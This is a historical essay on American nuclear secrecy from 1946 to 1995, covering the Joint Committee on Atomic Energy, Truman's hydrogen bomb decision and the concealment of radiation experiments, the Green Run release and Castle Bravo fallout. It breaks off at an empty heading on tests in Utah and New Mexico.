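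President Eisenhower asked for a new law in February 1954. He pointed out that the United States no longer had a monopoly on atomic weapons, and he wanted more cooperation with allies, better procedures for controlling information, and a larger role for private companies. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that August. The main changes to information policy were these:

| | Act of 1946 | Act of 1954 |
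|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Access to Restricted Data through contracts with the AEC | Access to certain categories for companies that accepted the AEC's security rules |
| Review | Release "from time to time" | Continuous review of Restricted Data and of the guides for classifying it |
| Transfer to other systems | No provision | Military data could move to the ordinary defense system, and data on foreign programs to intelligence agencies |
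| The Joint Committee's right to information | The AEC had to keep it informed | The Department of Defense also had to do so, and every agency had to answer its requests |
| Information that nobody had reviewed | Secret | Secret |
| Time limit on secrecy | None | None |

Companies, officers and the Joint Committee gained better access. For the public, the test for declassification became somewhat looser and officials had to keep reviewing what was secret, but the definition of Restricted Data hardly changed.

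Congress did consider a time limit. According to Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer who testified in 1957, the House bill had contained a clause under which data would stop being Restricted Data after three years unless officials specifically found that defense and security required another period of up to three years. Congress left the clause out. Under it, any data the AEC neglected would eventually have become public instead of staying secret. Officials could have kept the stockpile figure secret, but they would have had to renew that decision every three years.

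In 1956 a panel under Robert McKinney, which advised the Joint Committee on peaceful uses of atomic energy, recommended limiting the born-classified rule to weapons and protecting military uses of reactor technology under the ordinary executive-order system. The AEC's general manager, K. E. Fields, objected that this would let the armed forces decide which of their own reactor research to keep secret, when Congress had wanted a civilian agency to make such decisions. His objection had merit, though he was also defending his agency's power.

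Kenyon told the committee that the AEC had at first released information by the spoonful and more recently by the shovelful. He complained that outsiders still did not dare publish an original idea, because only the declassification staff knew for certain what was unclassified. V. Lawrence Parsegian, an engineering professor, said the rule kept universities from contributing. The committee last heard testimony specifically on the rule in 1958, as far as the House Committee on Government Operations could find.

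Nearly all these witnesses spoke for industry, patent holders or scientists, and asked for what those groups needed. The AEC opened much of reactor technology over time. Nobody with comparable influence asked for the facts voters needed to judge the weapons program, and those facts mostly stayed secret.

### Overseer or promoter

Admirers of the Joint Committee emphasize how much it knew and how hard it pushed. The 9/11 Commission suggested it as a model for overseeing intelligence. One scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service reported that people credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the nuclear submarine Nautilus from hostile admirals, and with almost all the progress in civilian atomic power. Pry argues more broadly that historians underrate Congress and that it often led the executive branch on nuclear weapons.

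The committee could make officials answer to it. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC from 1953 to 1958, withheld some information because he considered it part of his confidential advice to the president. Senator Clinton Anderson led a long fight against him, and Strauss declined a second term. The committee agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after McCone assured it that he shared its view of how to run the agency.

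But in most of these cases the committee was demanding a larger or faster program. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal studied the committee's first years in a 1961 report and then in a book, *Government of the Atom* (1963). The report described the committee as fairly passive until late 1949, after which it urged a "willing but cautious" AEC to expand. Green and Rosenthal thought its essential feature was its "positive sense of mission". Its members agreed that the country should develop atomic energy and knew what they wanted the AEC to do. People who share a program's aims can be excellent at finding delays and waste in it, but they are less likely to ask whether the country needs it, and almost nobody else in Congress had the information to ask.

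Green and Rosenthal also called the committee a "legislative-administrative hybrid", and some of its members were uneasy about this. Hosmer said in 1960 that he sometimes found only a "shadowy and blurred" understanding of which policies the committee should decide and which the AEC should. When Symington joined, the committee's closeness to the AEC and the Pentagon shocked him. He was especially disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program. A committee that helps make a decision in private has less reason to criticize it in public.

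The political scientist Robert Dahl had raised the wider problem in 1953, in an article called *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process*. He worried that secrecy had left very important choices to a small group whom the usual democratic controls could hardly reach. He later developed this concern into a theory of rule by experts.

The two judgments are compatible. The committee was strong in its dealings with the AEC and largely replaced debate in the rest of Congress, in both cases partly because it had information that other legislators lacked. It is hard to say how much of this was due to secrecy, because the committee also had exclusive control of legislation, long-serving members and a habit of unanimity, all of which would have made it powerful even if the subject had not been secret. Many legislators also seem to have been content to leave the subject to it. When Congress created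 the committee in 1946, hardly anyone discussed it on the floor of either house.

### Why Congress abolished it

The Joint Committee lost its power over civilian reactors, about which much of the information was by then public. As more nuclear power stations began operating, critics argued that the AEC could not both promote atomic energy and regulate its safety. Some of the committee's members began to agree with the critics, so it could no longer count on the unity that had made it hard to defeat. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a new energy research agency. The same year the House gave one of its own committees a role in overseeing nonmilitary nuclear energy.

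In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause published a study that portrayed the Joint Committee as a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Other critics said the committee listened only to the nuclear lobby and had failed to deal with the spread of nuclear technology to other countries. The House's Democratic majority took away the committee's legislative powers in January 1977, and both houses abolished it that August. Liberals wanted to slow the growth of nuclear energy and pay more attention to public health, the environment and the spread of weapons.

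The successful challenge was over power stations, where outsiders could examine the facts, and not over the stockpile, where they couldn't. That openness may have helped, but power stations were also closer to people's homes than most missile silos were, so it may not have been the main reason. The committee's work on nuclear weapons passed to the Armed Services committees, whose members it had kept out of its closed hearings. The definition of Restricted Data did not change.

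## The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949–1950

The Joint Committee pushed hardest for a larger program in the autumn of 1949, when its chairman, Brien McMahon, joined a campaign to build the hydrogen bomb. This weapon, then called the "Super", would get its energy by fusing light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones, and scientists expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The choice was partly moral, because a bomb of that size could hardly destroy a city's factories without killing most of the people nearby. The government decided in about four months, and for the first half of that time the public did not know that it was considering the bomb.

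### Who took part

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and American monitoring detected radioactive traces of the test within weeks. Truman at first wanted to keep the discovery secret to avoid a panic, as Wellerstein (2021) recounts in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*. AEC chairman David Lilienthal and other advisers persuaded him that the Soviets would probably announce the test anyway, and he told the country on September 23.

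On October 5 Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five commissioners, proposed a "quantum jump", an effort on the Super as large as the wartime bomb project if necessary. The Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez went to Washington and told McMahon they feared, for the first time, that the United States could lose a war. Edward Teller, who had worked on the idea since 1942, wrote to colleagues at Los Alamos that the country's position would be hopeless if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first.

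*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' part in the decision, names about 25 scientists who argued hard on one side or the other. The other participants included the rest of the AEC, the Joint Committee's 18 members, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the eleven officials who appear in the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949). That makes roughly 60 people. Aides and laboratory staff would raise the total, perhaps to a few hundred, in a country of about 150 million.

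### The advisers' report

The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for advice. Eight of its nine members met in Washington from October 28 to 30. They included James Conant, the president of Harvard, and the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should do without it.

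By law, the committee advised on "scientific and technical matters" (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*, 1952). But the AEC had asked broader questions, including whether the United States would clearly use a Super if it had one, and whether one would be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing bombs. These questions are hard to answer without also judging what a war should be allowed to destroy.

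The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) has a main part, which all eight members supported, and two annexes with separate opinions. Six members signed the majority annex, and Fermi and Rabi signed the other. The technical and moral claims in the three texts are fairly easy to separate.

| | Technical and military claims | Moral claims |
|---|---|---|
| Main report | A concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Only a full test could show whether it worked. Its power had no natural limit. It might or might not be cheaper than ordinary atomic bombs for the area destroyed. | Using it would go much further than the atomic bomb toward "exterminating civilian populations". An all-out effort would be wrong at that moment. |
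| Majority annex | The Soviets might not succeed within a decade. If they did and attacked, the existing type of bomb would be enough for reprisals. Radioactivity from a few Supers might have global effects. | The danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. The Super might become a weapon of genocide, and nobody should ever produce it. |
| Fermi and Rabi | The American stockpile was already adequate for retaliation. The United States could very probably detect another country's test. | Developing it was "wrong on fundamental ethical principles". Its use would deny the individuality and dignity of people in enemy countries. |

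The two annexes also recommended different policies. The majority wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, as an example that might limit "the totality of war". Fermi and Rabi wanted the president to invite other nations to join in a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge would be fairly safe even without inspections, because a country developing the weapon would have to test it, and others would probably detect the test.

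The members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and the same report recommended making atomic bombs available for battlefield use and studying how to produce more bomb material. Their opposition to the Super was also recent. The committee had supported slow work on it since 1947, and only nine days before the report Oppenheimer had written that it would be folly to oppose exploring it. Galison and Bernstein point out that the report did not explain this change. They also find that it left a central disagreement unexplored. The majority held that the United States could safely do without the Super whatever the Soviets did, and if that was right, it is unclear why Fermi and Rabi made renunciation depend on a pledge.

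The government classified all of this together, although the moral arguments contained nothing that would help anyone build a bomb. At the start of the committee's discussion, Conant had asked whether the government could declassify both the fact that it was considering such a weapon and what the weapon would do. Lilienthal answered that the president could announce it, but privately doubted that he would. The committee then recommended declassifying enough for a public statement of policy, which would explain the scale of the destruction but not how to set the weapon off.

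The AEC went further in its November 9 memorandum to Truman, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). The commissioners agreed that the general principles were so well known that discussing them in public would release no secrets, and they called public discussion inescapable, necessary and desirable. Strauss was on the West Coast and did not help draft the memorandum, but he had taken part in the discussions behind it. So the agency in charge of atomic secrets had told the president that he could open the moral question to the public without giving away technical information.

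### The case for the Super

Three of the commissioners, Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, advised against developing the hydrogen bomb at that time. Lilienthal thought Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap answer to their security problems, and that a bigger one would reinforce that mistake. The other two, Gordon Dean and Strauss, wanted to approach the Soviet government through secret channels about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to develop the bomb publicly if that failed. Dean warned that renouncing the hydrogen bomb would give the Soviets a potential monopoly while the United States still knew little about its military value.

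Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that the United States should not give up any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to have. He did not think the Soviet government would believe an American promise to abstain, or that moral arguments would restrain "a government of atheists". He added that if the United States renounced the Super and later changed its mind, the reversal might look like a declaration of hostile intent in the middle of a crisis.

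On November 21, McMahon sent Truman the most detailed rebuttal of the advisers. He accused them of inconsistency for claiming both that the Super was uniquely terrible and that it would add little to existing bombs. He saw no moral line between one large explosion and many small ones that did the same damage. He cited the wartime raids on Hamburg and Tokyo, which killed enormous numbers of people without atomic weapons. He suggested that an attacker could warn a city's inhabitants to leave, and that the Super could also be used against fleets, armies and airfields. He thought the real question was whether the United States could answer an attack in kind.

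The two sides disagreed less about the physics than about its implications. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousandfold increase in energy destroys only a hundred times the area. Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech and a member of the advisory committee, estimated that 30 ordinary atomic bombs could do the Super's job against any realistic target, and that each Super would use resources that could make eight ordinary bombs. After allowing for other costs, he thought the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed. McMahon calculated that it would take 143 ordinary bombs to match a Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. But he accepted that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, so the 143 figure mattered mainly if there were other targets of 1,000 square miles.

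The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The United States Military Position* (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb when the United States did not. The chiefs thought the bomb might deter war, and that the military arguments for it decisively outweighed "social, psychological and moral objections". They also wanted any decision about it to be a military secret of the highest classification. In a longer paper in January 1950, they denied that they intended to destroy large cities for their own sake. They said it was folly to argue in wartime about which weapon was more immoral, because war itself was immoral and the blame belonged to whoever started it.

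These were serious arguments, and the Soviet Union did start its own high-priority program at about the same time. But the officials making them had not worked out what the bomb was for. Robert LeBaron, who led the Pentagon's liaison committee with the AEC, admitted in mid-November that military analysts had not yet thought deeply about how to use it. He said that new weapons always led to new ideas for using them.

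### Truman's decision

After the AEC split, Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. Lilienthal opposed the Super and Johnson favored it, so Acheson had the deciding voice. He listened to Oppenheimer but could not see how the United States would persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. The three met only twice, on December 22 and January 31, partly because Acheson and Johnson distrusted each other.

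By late January the opposition was weakening. Smyth hinted to the Joint Committee that he might now support the bomb, and Pike said he did not know what his views were. On January 31 the three advisers recommended going ahead at least as far as a test. Acheson had wanted to include a statement that the president was deferring any decision on production, but he dropped it when Johnson objected. Lilienthal reluctantly agreed. They took the recommendation to Truman, who approved it in a seven-minute meeting.

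That day Truman (1950) announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that he had directed the AEC to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He did not mention that he had also ordered Lilienthal to see that no further official information on the subject came out without presidential approval. That afternoon Lilienthal told the advisory committee about the decision and the order, and found the meeting "like a funeral party".

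Formally, Truman had decided only to find out whether the weapon would work. The three advisers had raised the question of whether this would prejudge "the more fundamental decisions" about what to do after a successful test. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's review of American strategy, later quoted the passage. The decision very nearly did prejudge them, since on March 10, long before any test, Truman secretly approved preparations for producing the bomb. He acted partly because of the news that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs could have known much of value about the Super, since there had been almost nothing to know in 1946.

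### What reached the public

The public learned of the Super from a senator defending secrecy. On November 1, 1949, Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, appeared on a television show about whether the atomic program was too secretive. He argued that scientists had a passion for telling everything they knew. To show what they might reveal, he said they were trying to build a bomb with a thousand times the effect of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Wellerstein, who found the transcript, thinks this was a rambling attempt to win an argument rather than a deliberate leak.

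Hardly anyone noticed the remark for more than two weeks. Then, on November 18, the Washington Post put it on the front page. Truman was furious and barred government employees and advising scientists from discussing the subject publicly. Newspapers continued to print fragments of the dispute, so a public debate took place, but without most of the people who understood the subject best.

The order restricted the bomb's opponents more than its supporters. Senators and retired officials could speak freely, and they mostly wanted the bomb. The elder statesman Bernard Baruch and several leading senators publicly urged Truman to approve it. So did the scientists Harold Urey and Arthur Compton, who did not advise the government, although Compton also called for a full public discussion. The strongest opponents sat on the advisory committee, and Galison and Bernstein find that they appear to have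 obeyed the order. Before January 31, the public therefore knew roughly how powerful the weapon might be but did not know that eight of the government's scientific advisers had opposed an all-out effort to build it.

Some people who wanted secrecy opposed the hydrogen bomb, including Leo Szilard and the physicist Hans Bethe. Szilard feared that the public would give the wrong answer unless the government first made the Soviets a generous peace offer, and Bethe worried that a public quarrel would drive the Soviets into a race. McMahon, however, wanted both the bomb and publicity. He told Truman that the people of New York were entitled to know that a single merchant ship could one day destroy their city, and he thought the United States could not hide such a large program.

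More scientists spoke out after Truman had decided. Twelve prominent physicists asked the United States to pledge never to use the hydrogen bomb first. On February 12 Oppenheimer said on national television that making such decisions on the basis of secret facts was a grave danger, and that the relevant facts were of little use to an enemy. A few days earlier, when a reporter asked about McMahon's call for a nationwide debate, Truman had answered, "Public discussion helps every situation," according to the transcript of *The President's News Conference* (1950). His own restrictions remained in force when he said this.

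In March 1950 the AEC ordered its staff and consultants not to discuss even unclassified technical aspects of the hydrogen bomb. The Physics Today report *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) noted that the AEC had withdrawn the wording of this order, although the order itself apparently still applied. The AEC seems to have worried that readers would take anything its scientists said as officially confirmed. The order went beyond the born-secret rule, which applied only to facts that were still secret.

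### The burned magazines

Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, now refused to work on the Super. He wrote an article against it for *Scientific American*, which was running a four-part series on the bomb. Louis Ridenour, who had earlier criticized the AEC for withholding information, attacked the "bankruptcy of our secrecy policy" in the first part. Bethe sent his draft to colleagues, and it reached the AEC through them. The AEC telegraphed the magazine to stop publication, but part of the issue had already been printed. The historian Alfred McCoy retells the episode in *Scientific American*.

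On March 20, 1950, an AEC agent burned 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* and supervised the melting of four printing plates. The magazine removed four technical paragraphs and then printed the rest of the article, according to MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish*. The Press' *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) reported that the editors said they had not considered any of the deleted material secret. The publisher, Gerard Piel, said that some of it had already been published, and complained that under a strict reading of the AEC's policy "we could not teach physics".

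Bethe's moral argument survived the cuts, so readers could still learn why a leading physicist thought the decision was wrong. The AEC had a reason to treat him differently from other writers, because foreign scientists could learn from his choice of which published speculations to repeat. But readers would have found this hard to judge, because the AEC could not explain its objections without drawing attention to the same facts. The magazine complied without a court order, so no judge considered whether the AEC had the power to censor it. That question first reached a court in 1979, over another magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb.

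Some of the pressure on scientists had little to do with classification. Even those who obeyed the secrecy rules had good reason to keep quiet. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, recorded Strauss telling him that the Fuchs case would make many physicists "very careful of what they say publicly". According to *The G-Men and the H-Bomb*, by Schneir and Schneir, the FBI later investigated several eminent physicists, including Bethe.

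### Oppenheimer and Operation Candor

The United States first tested a hydrogen device on November 1, 1952, three days before a presidential election. The AEC treated the type of device as Restricted Data, so it could not tell voters that the most important weapons project of Truman's presidency had succeeded.

Oppenheimer, whose term on the advisory committee had ended that summer, was then leading a State Department panel on disarmament. The panel advised the government to tell Americans much more about the arms race. In July 1953 he made the case publicly in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. He compared the two powers to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life, and argued that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would do little to offset the Soviets' two-thousandth. He asked officials to describe the arms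 race to the public in rough but honest terms. He could not give the real figures, and he complained that he had to reveal the nature of the situation without revealing anything.

Oppenheimer thought secrecy also made officials reason badly. He recalled an air defense officer who had said that American policy was to protect the bomber force but not really the country, because protecting the country was too big a job. Oppenheimer believed such ideas lasted only because the people who knew the facts had nobody to discuss them with.

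President Eisenhower liked the idea of greater frankness. His staff planned a series of public talks called Operation Candor, and his aide C. D. Jackson worked on drafts of a presidential speech. Outside the government, The Harvard Crimson's *The People and the A-Bomb* (1953) argued that good defense policy needed public support, which people would give only if they realized that the biggest bomb was not in itself the best answer. But early drafts of the speech dwelt so much on mutual destruction that officials feared they would frighten people without offering hope. Strauss, who became AEC chairman that July, opposed releasing figures on the stockpile. In August the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device.

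The plan became Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on December 8, 1953. He disclosed that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions and that its stockpile had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. He did not say how many bombs there were. The speech gave the public a little of the candor Oppenheimer had asked for, but most of the attention went to its proposal for an international agency to share nuclear material for peaceful uses.

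Later that month the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, which it permanently withdrew in 1954. His opposition to the Super was among the charges. That June the AEC published the transcript of his hearing, which included parts of the advisers' report, among them the majority's statement that a super bomb should never be produced. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reprinted an exchange in which the AEC's lawyer used that sentence to challenge Oppenheimer's account of his position. Many Americans thus first read the committee's moral argument more than four years after the decision, when it was being used as evidence against Oppenheimer, who had helped write it.

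The government declassified all but a few details of the report in 1974. Readers could then see the whole argument, including the advisers' support for other atomic weapons and their request for a public statement. They could also see that little of the text was technical.

### Would openness have changed the outcome?

Several opponents of the Super believed that an open debate might have led to the opposite decision. Robert Bacher, a former AEC commissioner, implied this in a letter to Oppenheimer a week after the announcement, writing that misinformation and speculation had made sensible discussion impossible. Galison and Bernstein report that the advisory committee agreed.

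Truman's own explanation suggests otherwise. He told Lilienthal that the government could have re-examined the question quietly if Senator Johnson had not spoken, but that there was now so much talk and excitement that he had no real alternative to going ahead. This may have been an excuse, because he was already inclined to approve the bomb and thought the Joint Chiefs' January paper "made a lot of sense". Either way, public opinion seems unlikely to have pushed him toward restraint, and many members of the House cheered his announcement.

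A poll from the days around the announcement found 73 percent in favor of developing the bomb and 18 percent against. But when asked whether the government should first try for an agreement with the Soviet Union, respondents divided almost evenly, 48 percent to 45. By March, another poll found 68 percent in favor of seeking international control before proceeding and 23 percent against. More than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail, so many supporters seem to have thought it worth making anyway. The change came after several weeks of open argument by scientists, which fits the view that debate mattered. But it also came after the Fuchs case, and the questions in the two polls may have been worded differently.

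The people polled had heard only part of the argument. Nobody can know how they would have answered in January if they had read the advisers' report, but I would be surprised if a majority had supported unconditional renunciation four months after the Soviet test. Even the three of the AEC's five commissioners who took that position did not stay united behind it until the end of January.

Truman would more likely have made the Soviets an offer first. Fermi and Rabi had proposed one, Dean and Strauss wanted to try secret diplomacy, and McMahon had urged Truman to take the question to the United Nations. The idea had support on both sides of the secret debate and from about half the public, but Truman went ahead without a new proposal.

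Such an offer might not have worked. Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reviewed the decision after the report came out and concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct. He compared the dates of the two countries' tests and argued that the United States could have waited without much danger, because it already had a large and growing stock of ordinary atomic bombs. York knew how the race had turned out, which nobody did in 1949. Even if he was right about the decision, a well-informed public could still have made the same choice as Truman.

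## Fallout, human experiments and what secrecy kept from the people affected, 1947–1995

The argument over the hydrogen bomb was about people a future war might kill, but the nuclear program also exposed people to radiation in peacetime, including hospital patients, plant workers, and families who lived downwind of factories and test sites. The information kept from them concerned their own health. Officials often had a good military reason to hide how a weapon worked. It is less obvious why they needed to hide that someone had received a dose of radiation, but many of them wrote down their reasons, and a presidential inquiry published many of these documents in the 1990s.

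### The memorandum of April 1947

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the AEC injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how much of it the body retains. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two of the patients. He thought the declassification guide already allowed everything in it. The *ACHRE Report* (1995), written by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments after an inquiry ordered by President Clinton, describes what happened next.

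In February 1947 an AEC declassification officer rejected Friedell's advice. The officer thought the doctors had probably obtained the patients' consent, but the report contained no statement that they had. The officer wrote that the report's "coldly scientific manner" would have a very poor effect on the public, and that without the right legal documents the government was open to "a devastating lawsuit". In March the head of the AEC's Medical Division agreed with the public relations staff that releasing the report would be unwise, mainly for medical-legal reasons.

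On April 17, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC turned this decision into a general instruction. Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994) quotes him as wanting no release of documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He directed that such documents be classified secret, without mentioning any danger to national security, but made an exception for papers on the use of radioisotopes to treat disease.

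Staff at first applied the instruction broadly. According to the notes of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, H. A. Fidler, who ran declassification, recorded in May that his section was counting even routine checks on plant workers as human experiments. A colonel then told him that only deliberate experiments needed to be secret. In September Albert Holland, the AEC's acting medical adviser, proposed making all documents about "known medical or public health hazards" confidential. Under his proposal, medical research would be open only if, among other things, it would not cause "mass hysteria" or claims against the AEC. Public relations and insurance officials reviewed medical papers before declassification until at least April 1949.

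Objections to releasing research did not always succeed. In December 1948 the AEC's insurance branch opposed the release of a study of blood changes in ten Los Alamos workers. Deseret News' *Smoking Gun Targets Radiation Tests* (1994) quotes the branch's fear that labor unions could use the study to demand extra pay for hazardous work, and that it would put "a powerful weapon in the hands of a plaintiff's attorney". The AEC decided not to classify the study, although it stamped later ones "Official Use Only".

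The AEC also adopted better rules for experiments in 1947. Its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote that researchers must expect some benefit to the patient and, by November, that they must obtain "informed consent in writing". The AEC released information about secret experiments only if they met both conditions, and none of the 17 plutonium injections that doctors had given before his letters met either. A rule meant to protect patients therefore became a reason not to tell the public what had happened to earlier ones. The AEC hardly circulated the rule even among its own researchers. A fuller report on the injections, which formed the basis of safety procedures for plutonium workers, was unavailable to the public until 1971.

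### What the 1995 inquiry found

In November 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the Albuquerque Tribune, identified several of the plutonium patients by name. President Clinton appointed the inquiry in January 1994. Its 14 members included a citizen representative and experts in medicine, ethics, history and law, according to the American Institute of Physics. They had to examine experiments and intentional releases of radiation between 1944 and 1974, and to determine the ethical standards for judging them.

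Federal agencies searched their files and gave the members lists of experiments, which formed the core of a database. The members also held public hearings and private interviews and collected hundreds of thousands of pages of records. The Clinton administration's response put the total number of experiments at several thousand. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers that were unlikely to hurt anyone.

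The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that officials had withheld information for reasons of public relations and legal liability while publicly saying that only national security justified secrecy. But it found that from about 1950 the government very rarely classified the existence of research on human subjects. By 1955 less than 5 percent of the AEC's medical program was secret, according to the chairman of the AEC's biomedical advisers. Researchers continued to conceal some work by informal means. In the early 1950s, for example, those measuring fallout in human tissue used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants. The committee found clear evidence that public relations was a reason for secrecy about this program, but it had trouble finding a national security reason in the records of the time, and surviving participants could not easily reconstruct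 one.

Some people replied in 1993 that none of this was secret, because doctors had published many of the experiments in medical journals and a congressional staff report had described dozens of them in 1986. This is a fair objection to the most sensational accounts, but it applies less to the plutonium patients. Most of them were never told what doctors had injected, and an article in a specialist journal would not have helped them find out. Agencies had also lost or destroyed some records, so the inquiry often found a policy but could not establish how people had acted on it.

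### The Green Run, 1949

The Hanford plant in Washington State made plutonium by irradiating uranium fuel and then dissolving it in acid. Dissolving the fuel released iodine-131, a radioactive gas that collects in the thyroid gland. Half of it decays every eight days, so by 1949 operators usually let the fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it. In the early morning of December 3, 1949, they processed "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, and did not run the scrubbers that normally removed about 90 percent of the iodine. The Air Force wanted a strong plume to practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants.

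About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 went up the stack. (One curie is roughly the radioactivity of a gram of radium.) A later reanalysis, *Green Run*, estimated about 11,000, give or take 3,000. According to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*, the iodine settled on vegetation from Kettle Falls, near the Canadian border, to Klamath Falls in Oregon.

Hanford's staff soon knew that the test had gone badly. The weather kept the plume over the area for several days. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reports that radioactivity on plants reached 400 times the level then permitted as a permanent concentration, and in animal thyroids about 80 times. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk to personnel "negligible" but wrote that his safety staff would resist a repetition. Nobody there yet knew that children get most of their dose from the milk of cows grazing on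 contaminated pasture, so even a public warning might have left out the most useful advice.

The public heard nothing about the release. On October 7, the AEC had decided to publish a pamphlet, without specific numbers, on how it handled radioactive waste, to "dispel and allay possible latent hysteria". Eighteen days later, representatives of the AEC, the Air Force and General Electric met at Hanford and agreed on the release.

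The test stayed secret until February 1986, when the Department of Energy gave activists 19,000 pages of early Hanford records, in which reporters and residents found references to it. Mark Goodman, a physicist who studied the deliberate releases, notes that the government acknowledged the intelligence purpose only in 1993.

The inquiry accepted that the Air Force had needed to hide this purpose, since the Soviet Union could have used the knowledge to conceal its plants. But it distinguished between keeping secret that a hazard exists, why the government created it, and the technical means. A good reason to hide one of these may not be a reason to hide the others. For example, the public often knew that a bomb test was about to take place without learning how the bomb worked. The inquiry could not tell whether a similar warning had been possible at Hanford. A warning in December 1949 would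 have puzzled Soviet analysts, but they might not have learned much from it, because Hanford had other reasons to release iodine.

The Green Run was also a small part of what Hanford hid. Between 1944 and 1947 the plant had released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131 in ordinary production, about 80 times as much as in the Green Run. In 1946 security agents took a Hanford biologist to nearby farms, where he posed under a false name as a Department of Agriculture expert. He held a radiation detector over the animals' thyroids while the agents distracted the farmers. He later recalled that news of an iodine problem would have had "a tremendous public relations impact", and that other radioactive substances in the animals might have mattered to national defense.

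The two motives were also mixed in 1954, when Parker warned that Hanford might have to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing. Officials worried about the public's reaction, but they also worried that an enemy could use contamination figures to work out how much plutonium the plant made. Hanford published neither the figures nor a warning about the fish until many years later. The worry about the enemy was reasonable, but the plant could have warned people not to eat the fish without publishing the figures.

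### Castle Bravo, 1954

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. Forecasters had told the commanders at midnight that winds at some altitudes were blowing toward inhabited Rongelap Atoll, but the commanders went ahead. White radioactive ash fell on Rongelap within hours. American ships evacuated the islanders about two days later. By then the islanders had received a whole-body dose of roughly 175 rads, enough to cause radiation sickness. Many of the island's children later developed thyroid tumors.

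The AEC first announced only that it had detonated an atomic device. On March 11, after a serviceman's letter about the evacuees appeared in a Cincinnati newspaper, it added that a "routine atomic test" had unexpectedly exposed 28 Americans and 236 islanders to "some radioactivity". It said that no one had burns and that all were well. Many of the Rongelap people had visible burns within days, though perhaps not yet when the AEC wrote this.

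By then doctors were studying the islanders in a project classified as Secret Restricted Data. They had instructions not to discuss its purpose or findings with outsiders "due to possible adverse public reaction". The medical results stayed secret for a fairly short time, until the doctors published them in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1955.

The government could not control the news in Japan. The fishing boat Lucky Dragon No. 5 had been outside the announced danger zone, but its 23 crewmen came home on March 14 with radiation sickness. At a press conference on March 31, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss said that the boat must have been well inside the danger area and that the islanders had seemed to him "well and happy." One of the crewmen died that September. The boat's return helped start a public movement against nuclear testing.

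In this case, officials had a real weapons secret to protect. Japanese doctors asked which radioactive substances were in the ash so that they could treat the crew, but the AEC withheld its composition, which held clues to the bomb's design. Japanese chemists analyzed the ash themselves and found uranium-237. In 1955 the physicist Joseph Rotblat used such evidence to show publicly that much of the bomb's energy must have come from splitting ordinary uranium. The ash did reveal part of the design, as the AEC had feared, but the AEC's silence had not protected the secret because the bomb had spread fallout over the Pacific and others could analyze it.

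The AEC did not disclose the size of the contaminated area until February 15, 1955, when it announced that fallout had covered about 7,000 square miles so heavily that people there might have needed shelter or evacuation to survive. For almost a year, American cities had been planning evacuations for a nuclear attack without official information on how far downwind residents would still be in danger. The physicist Ralph Lapp worked out much of this information from reports about the Lucky Dragon and published his estimates before the AEC's announcement. The government published a detailed history of the tests in 1982 and released further records on the islanders in the 1990s.

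### Tests in Utah and New Mexico

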